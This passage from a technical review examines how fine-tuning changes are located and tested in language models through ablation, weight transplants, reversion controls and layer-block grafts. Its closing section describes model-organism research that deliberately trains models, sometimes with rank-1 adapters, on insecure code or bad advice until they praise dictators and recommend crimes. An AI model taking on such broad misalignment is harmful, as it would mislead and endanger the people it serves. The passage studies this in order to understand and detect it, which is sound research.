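Reversion can also understate a component's contribution because later layers respond to its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this for ablation, which removes a component's output while the model runs. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated for about 70% of the loss, according to Heimersheim and Nanda.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Three attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) perform most of the final step. Removing them lowers the right name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the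 sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

Researchers disagree about whether such backups switch on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most were active all along, as counterweights. In four chat models that judged statements true or false, they weakened the main neurons' signal by degrees and measured how components further along responded. For 68 of 81 components, the response followed a straight line, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Of these, 52 opposed the main signal even in the intact model. (Ahmad and colleagues had picked components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not hold more widely.)

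Both tests are affected when a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose an early component adds 10 points to the right answer and a later one subtracts 0.4 points for each of them, leaving a net 6. Removing the early component lowers the total by only 6 points because the later one stops subtracting 4, which can look as if it made up part of the loss. If fine-tuning created both components, transplanting the early one alone adds all 10 points, for a recovered share of 10/6, or about 1.67. Recovered shares can therefore exceed 1 without any measurement error.

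*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies a simpler mechanism, in which removing a component can shrink the residual stream and the final normalisation step then scales up what remains. Ahmad and colleagues found that this rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. All of these studies removed activations. Reverting weights usually disrupts the model less, because the component still does what it did in the base model, but later layers can compensate in the same ways.

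### Two medical models

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), by researchers at Oracle Health AI and two universities, applies both tests to released medical models. MedGemma-4B is Google's medical version of Gemma-3-4B, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B is derived from Qwen2.5-7B. In both cases, the "base" model had already been instruction-tuned.

The researchers scored the models on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions. MedGemma answered 58.2% correctly and Gemma 49.8%, while HuatuoGPT gained 4.5 percentage points over Qwen. These gains amount to about 153 and 82 questions, so a recovered share of 0.1 corresponds to about 15 questions in the first pair and 8 in the second.

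They first screened the changes by size and found them throughout both models, in every kind of matrix. In Gemma, the attention matrices hold 16.7% of the weights but 35.0% of the update energy. That is 2.7 times as much energy per weight as in the MLPs, so anyone looking for unusually large changes would start with attention. In Qwen, the MLPs hold about 87% of the weights and 88% of the energy.

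Next, they transplanted the changes in all the decoder matrices (the attention and MLP matrices of the text model), leaving out embeddings, normalisation gains and output heads. This recovered 0.974 of the medical gain in Gemma and 1.183 in Qwen. Without this check, a low score for one component might only have meant that the gain depended on weights outside the test. The excess over 1 in Qwen is about 15 questions and could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 0.962 to 1.547.

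The researchers then transplanted individual components and compared them with random parts of the same update. The figures for random parts are averages over ten draws.

| Transplanted part | Gemma to MedGemma | Qwen to HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All decoder matrices | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| MLP matrices | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random, as many weights as the MLPs | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random, as much energy as the MLPs | 0.563 | 1.098 |
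| Attention and down-projections | 0.510 | 0.841 |
| Random, as many weights as these | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| Random, as much energy as these | 0.416 | 0.660 |

Reverting the MLPs left 0.359 of the gain in MedGemma and 0.293 in HuatuoGPT, while reverting attention left 0.699 and 0.756. On both tests, the MLPs matter more than attention. But random parts with the same number of weights did better than the MLPs in both pairs, and the researchers conclude that no component family uniquely explains the medical gain.

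Reverting attention should give the same model as transplanting the MLPs. In Gemma both score 0.699, but in Qwen reverting attention scores 0.756 and transplanting the MLPs scores 1.024, a difference of about 22 questions. The paper doesn't explain this, but the Qwen reversions may have started from the released HuatuoGPT, whose embeddings and normalisation gains may also have changed, rather than from Qwen with the decoder change added.

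The two-part example has a real counterpart in Qwen. The researchers transplanted each of the seven kinds of matrix alone, and then transplanted everything except that kind. The up-projections, which expand each token's vector in the MLP, recovered 0.439 alone, but leaving them out did not reduce recovery (1.183 with or without them). The whole change recovers 1.18. Adding up the seven shares recovered alone overstates this total, at 1.54, while adding up the seven reductions from leaving a kind out greatly understates it, at 0.35.

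Reversion might still be useful as a repair if it could undo a specialist's side effects without losing the medical gain. The researchers took the non-medical tests on which each specialist had become worse and measured how much of the loss each reversion recovered. Reverting the MLPs recovered more than reverting attention (0.593 against 0.279 in MedGemma, and 0.986 against 0.387 in HuatuoGPT), but it also reduced medical performance much more.

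For MedGemma, scaling down the whole change worked better than reverting either component's share. Halving the whole change kept 0.863 of the medical gain and recovered 0.744 of the losses. Reverting the MLPs halfway kept about as much of the gain, 0.876, but recovered only 0.384 of the losses. The loss figures are very uncertain, and some of the losses are probably due to chance because the tests were chosen for their fallen scores.

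### What a matched control compares

A component that holds most of a change will recover much of the gain even if there is nothing special about it. The first-order account shows why. In one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the change to part $S$ is $\Delta W_S = -\eta\, g_S$, where $g_S$ is the gradient of the loss $L$. The resulting change in the loss is

$$\Delta L_S \approx g_S \cdot \Delta W_S = -\frac{\lVert \Delta W_S\rVert_F^2}{\eta}.$$

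Each part's share of the improvement equals its share of the update energy. A component with 88% of the energy would account for 88% of the improvement, whatever it computes. Real training takes many steps and normally uses Adam, so the equality won't hold exactly, but it is a sensible default expectation.

A matched control measures how much a component would recover because of its size alone. The researcher transplants random parts of the same weight difference, matched to the tested component in number of weights or in energy, and repeats this with several draws. If the component recovers clearly more than the random parts, something other than its size must be responsible.

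In Gemma, a random part recovers a share of the gain close to its share of the weights. Random parts with about 43%, 44%, 71% and 83% of the weights recovered 0.437, 0.417, 0.703 and 0.814 of the gain. The 43% and 71% parts come from controls matched on the number of matrices, which matches size poorly because MLP matrices are larger than attention matrices. The attention matrices and down-projections make up 170 of Gemma's 238 decoder matrices but only 44% of the weights, while 170 matrices drawn at random have 71% on average, so it isn't surprising that the random control recovered more of the gain (0.703 against 0.510).

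A control should also exclude the part under test. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested swaps between two versions of a model. Two supposedly random sets of layers happened to include one of the layers of interest, and they transferred 0.63 to 0.74 of the effect. New random sets that excluded the layers of interest all transferred less than 0.3.

The MLPs in the medical models are too large for this control, because any set with as many weights must contain at least 80% of the MLP weights in Gemma and 86% in Qwen. The control set therefore consists of most of the MLP weights plus some attention weights. Its better score shows that the attention change contributes something, but doesn't show that the MLP change is interchangeable with the rest.

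The energy-matched control for Gemma can overlap less, because Gemma's MLPs hold only 65% of the energy. In that comparison the MLPs did better, with 0.699 against an average of 0.563 (standard deviation 0.100 between draws). Qwen's attention matrices and down-projections are a stronger case, since they recovered 0.841 and the best of the twenty draws matched for weights or energy reached 0.817. Which component is chosen therefore seems to matter somewhat, even in these models.

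For small parts, size can be actively misleading. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, copied activations from a 1.4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on biomedical questions into its base. Copying the three components that had scored best when tested one at a time recovered 76% of the improvement in answer likelihood. Three random components recovered 3.5%. The three whose activations had changed most made the base model worse, by 80% of the improvement. (More than half of the improvement came from learning to end the answer at the right point, so this is partly a result about formatting.)

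Asiaee also used the size of the weight change to choose which blocks to train with LoRA. In a smaller model, training the blocks whose weights had changed most gave no better results on mathematics problems than training random blocks, and slightly worse results on average on two other tests.

### Attention and MLP changes in CLIP

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, ran both tests on CLIP, a model that links images and text. They fine-tuned only the last six blocks of its image network to classify synthetic financial charts, flowers, satellite images and aircraft. They then reverted or kept the changes to the attention value and output matrices (VO) and those to the MLPs. The fourth and sixth columns give the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

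| Task | Accuracy before and after | VO alone recovers | Undoing VO costs | MLP alone recovers | Undoing MLP costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 0.808 | 0.0 | 0.989 | 1.4 |
| Flowers | 78.7% → 99.0% | 0.547 | 1.5 | 0.862 | 5.0 |
| Satellite images | 47.0% → 97.7% | 0.869 | 1.0 | 0.960 | 2.4 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 0.428 | 6.1 | 0.682 | 12.7 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 69.7% → 97.4% | 0.438 | 3.0 | 0.808 | 12.4 |

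On charts, undoing the VO changes does not reduce accuracy, yet keeping only those changes recovers four fifths of the gain. Liao and colleagues had expected VO to recover at most a quarter, but it recovered more than that on every task.

Accuracy doesn't capture the whole effect, as in the two-part example. When Liao and colleagues undid the VO changes, accuracy on charts stayed the same, but the right answer's average lead over the best wrong one fell from 7.58 to 6.06. The lead fell on all five tasks, so the VO changes contributed to the scores on each, even where the answers didn't depend on them.

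To see whether the two components recover the same behaviour, Liao and colleagues looked at the images that the original model had misclassified. On charts, 79% of these images were corrected by both the VO-only model and the MLP-only model. Each model corrected so many that 77% would be corrected by both even if their corrections were independent. On aircraft, the overlap exceeded the level expected by chance by more (25% against about 14%), but this may only mean that some images are easier for any partly trained model.

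Liao and colleagues compared the VO changes with ten random subsets that had the same number of weights in each block. The VO changes did better than all ten on every task. On charts, they recovered 0.745 of the improvement in loss, while the random subsets averaged 0.555. On aircraft, the figures were 0.504 and 0.280.

Another experiment shows how much the result of a removal test depends on what else is in the model. Liao and colleagues found 56 directions matching financial terms in the VO changes for charts, and deleted them from the output matrices. This lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in the fully tuned model. In the model with only the VO changes, it lowered accuracy by about 31 points more than deleting random directions did. The deletions also remove pre-trained weights along the same directions, and these weights are much larger than the changes, so the experiment doesn't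 measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

### Why the controls gave different answers

The medical models' results conflict with CLIP's less than they seem to, because the controls test different things in components of very different size. VO makes up one sixth of the weights in each CLIP block, so a control of the same size can consist mostly of other weights. The MLPs make up at least five sixths of the medical models' decoder weights, which leaves much less room for such a control. Liao and colleagues didn't run a size-matched control for CLIP's MLPs, which hold two thirds of each block's main weights, so the high recovered shares for those MLPs may partly reflect their size.

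The CLIP controls also scatter their choices over single entries instead of taking whole components. If a random subset keeps one sixth of the entries of a matrix, its expected effect on an input $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta W_{\text{random}}\, a] = \tfrac{1}{6}\,\Delta W a.$$

Each matrix has about a million entries or more, so most draws should behave much like the whole change at one-sixth strength, which would explain why the ten draws on charts differed by only 0.002. The test then compares VO, with one sixth of the weights, at full strength against all the weights at one-sixth strength. The result suggests that VO supplies more than its proportional share of the improvement. The subsets contain the same number of weights, but their changes differ in norm, so some of VO's advantage may come from larger changes per weight. The medical study matched energy, and its results were mixed.

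Which layers were trained probably matters too. In the CLIP experiment, the first 18 of the larger model's 24 blocks were frozen, so the whole improvement came from the last six. That close to the output, attention and MLPs can each move the image's vector fairly directly towards the right label, which would make them good substitutes for each other. The medical updates span the whole decoder, and an early change may help only if later layers have changed to match. Repeating the CLIP experiment with all blocks trainable would test this.

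The medical gains are also much smaller. A difference of 0.1 in recovered share is about 66 images on the chart task but only 8 questions for HuatuoGPT, so the medical study could easily miss a moderate advantage for one component.

### Coarse parts and hybrid models

The MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model contain billions of weights spread across every layer, so a result about all of them barely narrows down where a behaviour was installed. Researchers have begun to test smaller parts. *Weight Patching* transplants the fine-tuned weights of single attention heads and MLP neurons into the base model. It scores each one by whether an internal vector moves towards a direction associated with following instructions, but this doesn't measure whether the model follows them.

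Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, divided the change by position in the text instead. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts about films, then used the fine-tuned weights only while the model processed certain tokens. Using them only on an actor's name was sometimes enough for the model to name the actor's co-star, and so was using them only on the last token before the answer, which suggests that the model can retrieve the same fact by two routes. Accuracy stayed near zero when they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except in these two places.

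Both the medical and CLIP studies test models by having them pick from a fixed list. A hybrid may pick the right option and still be unable to write a sound answer of its own, so a recovered share of 0.8 on multiple-choice questions doesn't mean that 80% of a specialist's medical ability has transferred.

Hybrids can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test, because training never produced this combination of weights and later layers may receive activations unlike any they were trained on. Nief and colleagues found that their hybrids sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the". A low recovered share can therefore mean that the part lacks the ability or that the mixture has damaged the model. Scores on unrelated tasks help distinguish the two. Gemma with only the MLP changes recovered only 0.699 of the medical gain, but it scored slightly better than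 MedGemma on the non-medical tests where MedGemma's scores had fallen, so general damage is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

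## Moving blocks of layers between models

A transplant can move anything from a few thousand single weights to a whole block of layers. The researcher has to choose which weights or layers to move, and the obvious rule, given the layer profile, is to move the ones that changed most. This rule does badly compared with the alternatives researchers have tried, though partly for reasons that have little to do with where a behaviour is.

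### A skill in 8,500 weights

An early comparison comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 13 tasks such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. For each task, they looked for a small set of weights that would carry the new skill into the base model. If a mask $\gamma$ has a 1 for every weight to be moved and a 0 for every other weight, the resulting model is

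$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{\text{base}} + \gamma \odot \Delta W,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They started with a mask of the 0.001% of weights that had moved furthest, then adjusted it with 100 steps of gradient descent to lower the loss on the task.

With the larger training sets, masks of at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. That percentage includes accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 88.0% after fine-tuning and 84.7% with the mask. Guessing scores 50%, so if the base model only guesses, the mask recovers 91% of the gain from fine-tuning.

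Choosing the same number of weights only by how far they had moved did much worse. The size of the change was still useful, since the search started from the most-changed weights and kept many of them. A layer profile would also miss a set this small, which would be only about 700 of the 7 million weights in each layer if spread evenly over the model's 12 layers.

One objection is that choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million is itself a form of training. The search used the task's data, so it could have produced a solution that the fine-tuned model doesn't use. The model with the mask and the fine-tuned model gave the same answer 95% of the time on single-sentence tasks and 89% of the time on sentence pairs, which suggests that they work in similar ways. But the model with the mask was much less overconfident, so the changes to the other weights had effects too.

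The optimiser also affects whether a small mask works. Most of these experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained on a single task with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, they found no small mask that worked unless they added a penalty on the weights' total movement. This is likely because Adam makes the weights' steps more equal in size, which spreads the skill over more weights. A model trained with AdamW on several tasks at once did have small masks, so Adam doesn't always prevent them. But most developers use some form of Adam, so an analyst can't assume that a small set of weights holds a released model's skill.

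### Tracing a fact and editing it

Localisation researchers often assume that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts that models had learned in pre-training.

They located the facts by causal tracing. In their example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then copy the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect of those layers is the share of the lost probability that this restores.

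Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They then edited each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single MLP down-projection so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edit success should rise with the size of the tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

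These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because at every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly how badly edits worked in the last layer. The follow-up experiments provide stronger evidence for the result. They used other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

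Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing results can be correct without showing which layer to edit. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts in English and two models, neither larger than GPT-J.

The same gap matters when looking for where fine-tuning installed a behaviour, because a successful edit shows that a layer can carry the behaviour without showing that training put it there. Similarly, the freezing experiments on BERT showed that a task can be learned in various places. A transplant is better evidence because it uses only changes that training made.

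### Where a behaviour starts and where it shows

*Weight Patching* separates the two questions for fine-tuned models by testing each component in two ways. One test copies the component's activations from the tuned model into the base model, with both models run on the same prompt. The other copies the component's weights. Copying activations also brings in the effects of changes in earlier layers, while copying weights brings in only the component's own change. A component whose weights never changed can therefore score highly on the activation test but scores zero on the weight test.

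The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters on six formatting instructions, such as writing only in capitals or avoiding commas. To score a component, they first took the average difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction. This gives a direction associated with following it. They read the stream at the layer where adding this direction to the base model best restored the behaviour, which was layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model. If $F$ is the similarity between the stream at that layer and the direction, the score of component $c$ is

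$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from the tuned model}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}.$$

This is a recovered share with an internal direction in place of a test score.

For the capitals instruction, the activation test mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while the weight test mainly identified MLP neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two lists. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads in the tuned model badly damaged the behaviour, but putting those heads into the base model produced little of it. The early neurons were important in both interventions. The researchers conclude that early neurons start the signal, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into text. An auditor who looked only at activations would find the behaviour several layers after the weight changes that start it.

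Moving the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models also recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' accuracy on these instructions, measured on the text the models produced. Components chosen by the weight test recovered more than those chosen by the activation test. The researchers also used the scores to merge a coding model with an instruction-tuned model, weighting each component separately. The merged model scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for a plain average and 35.5 for the instruction-tuned model alone.

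The evidence for the full chain from early neurons to middle heads is weaker. The researchers traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads, and about 35% of these neurons were also on the list from the weight test. That is far more than expected by chance, but the method itself produces some of the overlap, because both lists come from multiplying the same weight changes by closely related gradients.

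Only components before the reading layer can affect $F$, so $F$ favours early components. This may not matter much, since scoring components by their effect on next-word probabilities gave nearly the same ranking in the 8-billion-parameter model. The choice of instructions is a more serious restriction. The researchers chose these six because each had a direction strong enough to use, unlike the other instructions in IFEval, so the findings may apply only to behaviours that a single direction can switch on. Even among the six, the important components differed. Moving 2,000 early neurons chosen for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction, so "instruction following" has no single location in these models.

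Testing every neuron exactly took 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest. The first-order formula, which multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of $F$, takes less than half a minute. In the smallest model, 80% of the formula's top 1,000 neurons matched the exact ranking, but in the largest only 49% did.

### Choosing layers by activations

Whole blocks of layers are easier to test because there are far fewer of them. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied toxicity in GPT-2) moved blocks from reasoning models into instruction-tuned ones. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. Each set contained a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained to reason at length.

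Lee and colleagues chose the blocks using a method from brain imaging. They ran 87 mathematics problems (MATH-87) through the base and reasoning models and recorded activations at 11 points in each layer. They used CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of points within each model. Diffusion-map embedding then placed the points along a single axis, with two points close together if they were similar to the same other points. The researchers aligned the two models' axes and measured how far each layer had shifted along the axis, which they call its displacement. They smoothed the displacements and took the longest run of neighbouring layers with at least 70% of the highest displacement. The blocks covered 15% to 35% of the layers.

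Displacement was almost uncorrelated with relative weight change, with a median rank correlation of −0.014 across 12 comparisons of a base model with a fine-tuned one.

They then copied every weight in the chosen span from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned model, without further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on MATH-87, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. For comparison, they also copied spans of the same width centred as nearly as possible on the peak of the weight change. The spans chosen by displacement did better than these in all 18 combinations of model and test, by 7.1 points on average.

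The table lists the layers involved, counting from 0. Its last column shows the span the displacement method selects if it compares the reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model.

| Model | Number of layers | Chosen span | Span at weight-change peak | Span with instruction-tuned reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 26 | 16–24 | 0–8 | 1–4 |
| Ministral 8B | 34 | 25–31 | 1–7 | 0–4 |
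| Ministral 14B | 40 | 16–21 | 0–5 | 7–13 |
| Qwen 7B | 28 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 4–18 |
| Qwen 14B | 48 | 25–31 | 1–7 | 23–29 |
| Llama 8B | 32 | 15–22 | 21–28 | 17–22 |

In four of the six models, relative weight change peaked near the input. Early layers are a bad place for a transplant whatever they contain, because every later layer depends on their output. In a separate experiment with OLMo 3 7B, replacing layers 0–6 lowered accuracy by 14 points. Part of the advantage over transplanting at the weight-change peaks therefore comes from avoiding early layers.

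That is only part of the advantage, though. Lee and colleagues also tried a block of the same width in the middle of each model. For Ministral 14B, this was the chosen span. In the other five models, the chosen span did better in 13 of 15 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average. Blocks chosen by a simpler measure of change in CKA did worse than the chosen spans in all 18 comparisons, so the success is specific to this method rather than shared by activation measures in general.

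### How large the gains are

The average gains are small in absolute terms. On MATH-87, 3.2 points is about three problems. The models answered each of the 30 problems in an AIME paper four times, so 4.2 points is about five answers out of 120. The 95% intervals exclude zero (0.8 to 5.6 for MATH-87), but they come from three runs on the same problems and don't account for how the gains might vary with different problems.

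Accuracy also fell in two cases, both on AIME 2024. Llama 8B went from 5.0% to 3.1%, and Ministral 14B from 48.1% to 47.5%. The Ministral drop is probably noise, since the same transplant raised accuracy from 45.0% to 51.9% in another evaluation with a different prompt layout.

The evidence that the chosen spans do little damage is stronger. After the transplant, the models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for blocks of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen span. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously missed, compared with 10.0%. One transplant can therefore score higher than another because it brings in more of the new ability, breaks less of the old one, or both, and average accuracy doesn't show which.

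Reasoning models write longer solutions, and the transplants lengthened the host's solutions too. To check whether length alone could explain the gains, Lee and colleagues made five unmodified hosts continue whenever they stopped early. On AIME, four of the five did better with the transplant than with forced continuation, so extra length is unlikely to be the main cause.

Another test used the 413 problems from MATH-500, the set from which MATH-87 comes, that had played no part in choosing the spans. Accuracy rose in five of the six models and fell by one point in Ministral 14B. For the three models where the reasoning version was clearly better than the host, these results give a recovered share, with the instruction-tuned model taking the place of the base:

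| Model | Host | With chosen span | Reasoning model | Recovered share | Share of layers moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% | 0.10 | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 0.21 | 25% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% | 0.17 | 15% |

The spans recovered about as much of the lead as their share of the layers, or less. Most of what makes these reasoning models better either lies elsewhere or works only when more of the layers move together. Lee and colleagues call each span a "reasoning-related region", which is fair if it means a good place for a transplant, but the figures don't support the idea that the reasoning is concentrated there. (In the larger two Ministral sets, the reasoning model scored below the host on these problems, so there was no lead to recover.)

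### How much the span depends on the method

Other mathematics problems mostly lead to different layers, though they should lead to roughly the same ones if the spans mark where reasoning training acted. The span selected with AIME 2024 problems overlapped the original in two of six models, and the span selected with AIME 2025 problems overlapped it in none. The AIME spans were also less useful. Lee and colleagues compared each selected span with three random blocks of the same width, on the test that had supplied the problems. With MATH-87, the selected span beat the random blocks' average in all but one of the six models. With the AIME problems, it did so in only three models for the 2024 paper and in a single model for the 2025 paper.

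They suggest that the method works better with problems the models can solve. This is plausible, since activations on problems neither model can solve may contain little information about what one has learned. But the input sets also differ in size and content. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour also wouldn't know which inputs to use.

In some models, the choice of threshold strongly affects which layers are selected. For Llama 8B, the 70% rule selected 15 of 32 layers, so Lee and colleagues raised it to 85% for that model alone, which selected eight layers. In Qwen 7B, a threshold of 80% would have moved the span from layers 12–18 to layers 4–7. The spans in Qwen 14B and Ministral 14B hardly changed at any threshold.

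### What the host already contains

The host in these experiments isn't the base model, which complicates what the transplant tests. In the layers it replaces, it changes the host's weights by

$$W_{\text{reasoning}} - W_{\text{instruct}} = \Delta W_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta W_{\text{instruct}}.$$

Moving a block of layers from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned host adds the reasoning model's change and removes the host's own instruction tuning in those layers. A block can do badly because it contains little of the reasoning ability, or because the host needed the tuning it lost. Lee and colleagues chose instruction-tuned hosts because these models reliably follow the test prompts, which avoids mistaking better formatting for better mathematics.

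Comparing the reasoning model with the host would match the transplanted difference more closely, but in all three Ministral sets it selects entirely different layers (see the table of spans). Lee and colleagues didn't test those exact spans, but blocks that overlapped them scored 1.5 to 22.2 points lower than the original spans in all nine comparisons. So selecting layers works better when the measured difference leaves out part of what the transplant changes, which is hard to explain if displacement simply marks where the new ability is.

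In the experiment with OLMo 3 7B, Lee and colleagues moved seven layers at a time from a version fine-tuned to reason into the base model, at 13 positions. The base model alone solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems. With layers 8–14, the span they had followed through training, it solved 41.7. Three other positions did better, the best being layers 22–28 with 44.7. Layers 8–14 had been the best position with a donor from an earlier point in training, so the ranking isn't stable. Results also varied a lot between runs.

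The last layers behaved differently. Layers 24–30 from a donor at 8,000 training steps raised the score to 42.3, but the same layers from the finished model lowered it to 12.3. A likely explanation is that the last layers had gradually adapted to activations that only the fine-tuned earlier layers produce, a kind of mismatch that can damage any hybrid. The same mismatch could affect swaps like those in OLMo 2, where the last fifth of the layers had hardly any effect on the base model's knowledge score.

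Lee and colleagues also tested a medical model, UltraMedical, in both directions. Its parent is the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, so the two differ only in the medical training. They used medical questions to select layers 13–18, then moved those layers into the parent. The parent's accuracy on 1,273 medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, compared with 73.0% for the medical model. Moving 19% of the layers therefore gave a recovered share of 0.66. The effect is far more concentrated than in the reasoning models, although they report no other block of six layers for comparison.

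Reverting the same layers in the medical model did not reduce accuracy, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%. The medical changes outside layers 13–18 therefore recover the whole gain on their own, with a share of 1.09. The interaction term is $1 - 0.66 - 1.09 = -0.75$, which is strongly negative because each set of changes can recover most of the gain without the other.

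## Behaviours planted under known conditions

With a released model such as UltraMedical, researchers have to work out from the weights what training did and where. When they plant a behaviour themselves, they choose the data, the training method and the layers that may change, so they can check what they infer from the weights against what they know they did. They can also train a matched control, which differs from the planted model in one respect, such as being trained on harmless instead of harmful data. Safety researchers call models with planted behaviours model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

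### One layer or all of them

Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. Later that year Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), their work shows that the effect holds across model families, sizes and training methods, and that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to produce it.

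A rank-1 adapter has a single output direction, so it can only add the same vector in varying amounts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. Both one rank-1 adapter, with a multiplier $s$ of 256, and rank-32 adapters on all the matrices they targeted produced misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained rank-32 adapters throughout Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. On 168 prompts about other subjects, 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned.

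Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, compared one layer with all layers for a related behaviour. They trained models to make risky choices, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model gets the user to say a target word. They then asked each model about itself, for instance whether the code it writes is secure. The scores are the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

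| Training | Model | Best single layer | Rank 1, that layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Word game, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 16 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Word game, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 16 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Each single-layer adapter changed only one MLP down-projection, which meant training about 33,000 parameters in the 32-billion-parameter model. The all-layer adapters' rank is listed as 32 in the results table but 64 in the appendix. Reporting only the best layer slightly favours the single-layer method, and the best layer may differ between models because the models themselves differ.

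Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, avoided the second problem by trying adapters in many layers of one model, Gemma 3 12B. They trained it to make risky or safe choices and tested whether it could describe its attitude to risk. A single adapter in any layer from roughly 20 to 30 worked as well as adapters in every layer at once. When the task was to identify a hidden mathematical function from examples of its output, an adapter in layer 2 worked best and adapters in late layers worked badly. Using adapters in every layer at once almost completely failed, probably because they overfitted the training examples.

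The trainer can therefore choose which layers to put a behaviour into, though not every layer works. But training different layers can produce similar scores through different mechanisms. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added to the activations at one layer, to improve a model's reasoning. Vectors at many different layers recovered much of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector at the last layer worked mainly by making the model open its answers with words such as "To" or "Step". Starting the answers with those words, without the vector, gave about three quarters of that vector's gain.

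If only one layer changed, reverting it restores the base model and transplanting it reproduces the fine-tuned one, so the layer profile shows exactly where the behaviour was installed. But, as with the OLMo 2 models trained one segment at a time, the profile doesn't show which layers would have learned the behaviour if all had been trainable.

The fine-tuning method can also affect whether a behaviour appears. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. However, the learning rates also differed, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce widespread misalignment, at about 19%, so full fine-tuning doesn't generally prevent it.

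### What the rest of the model supplies

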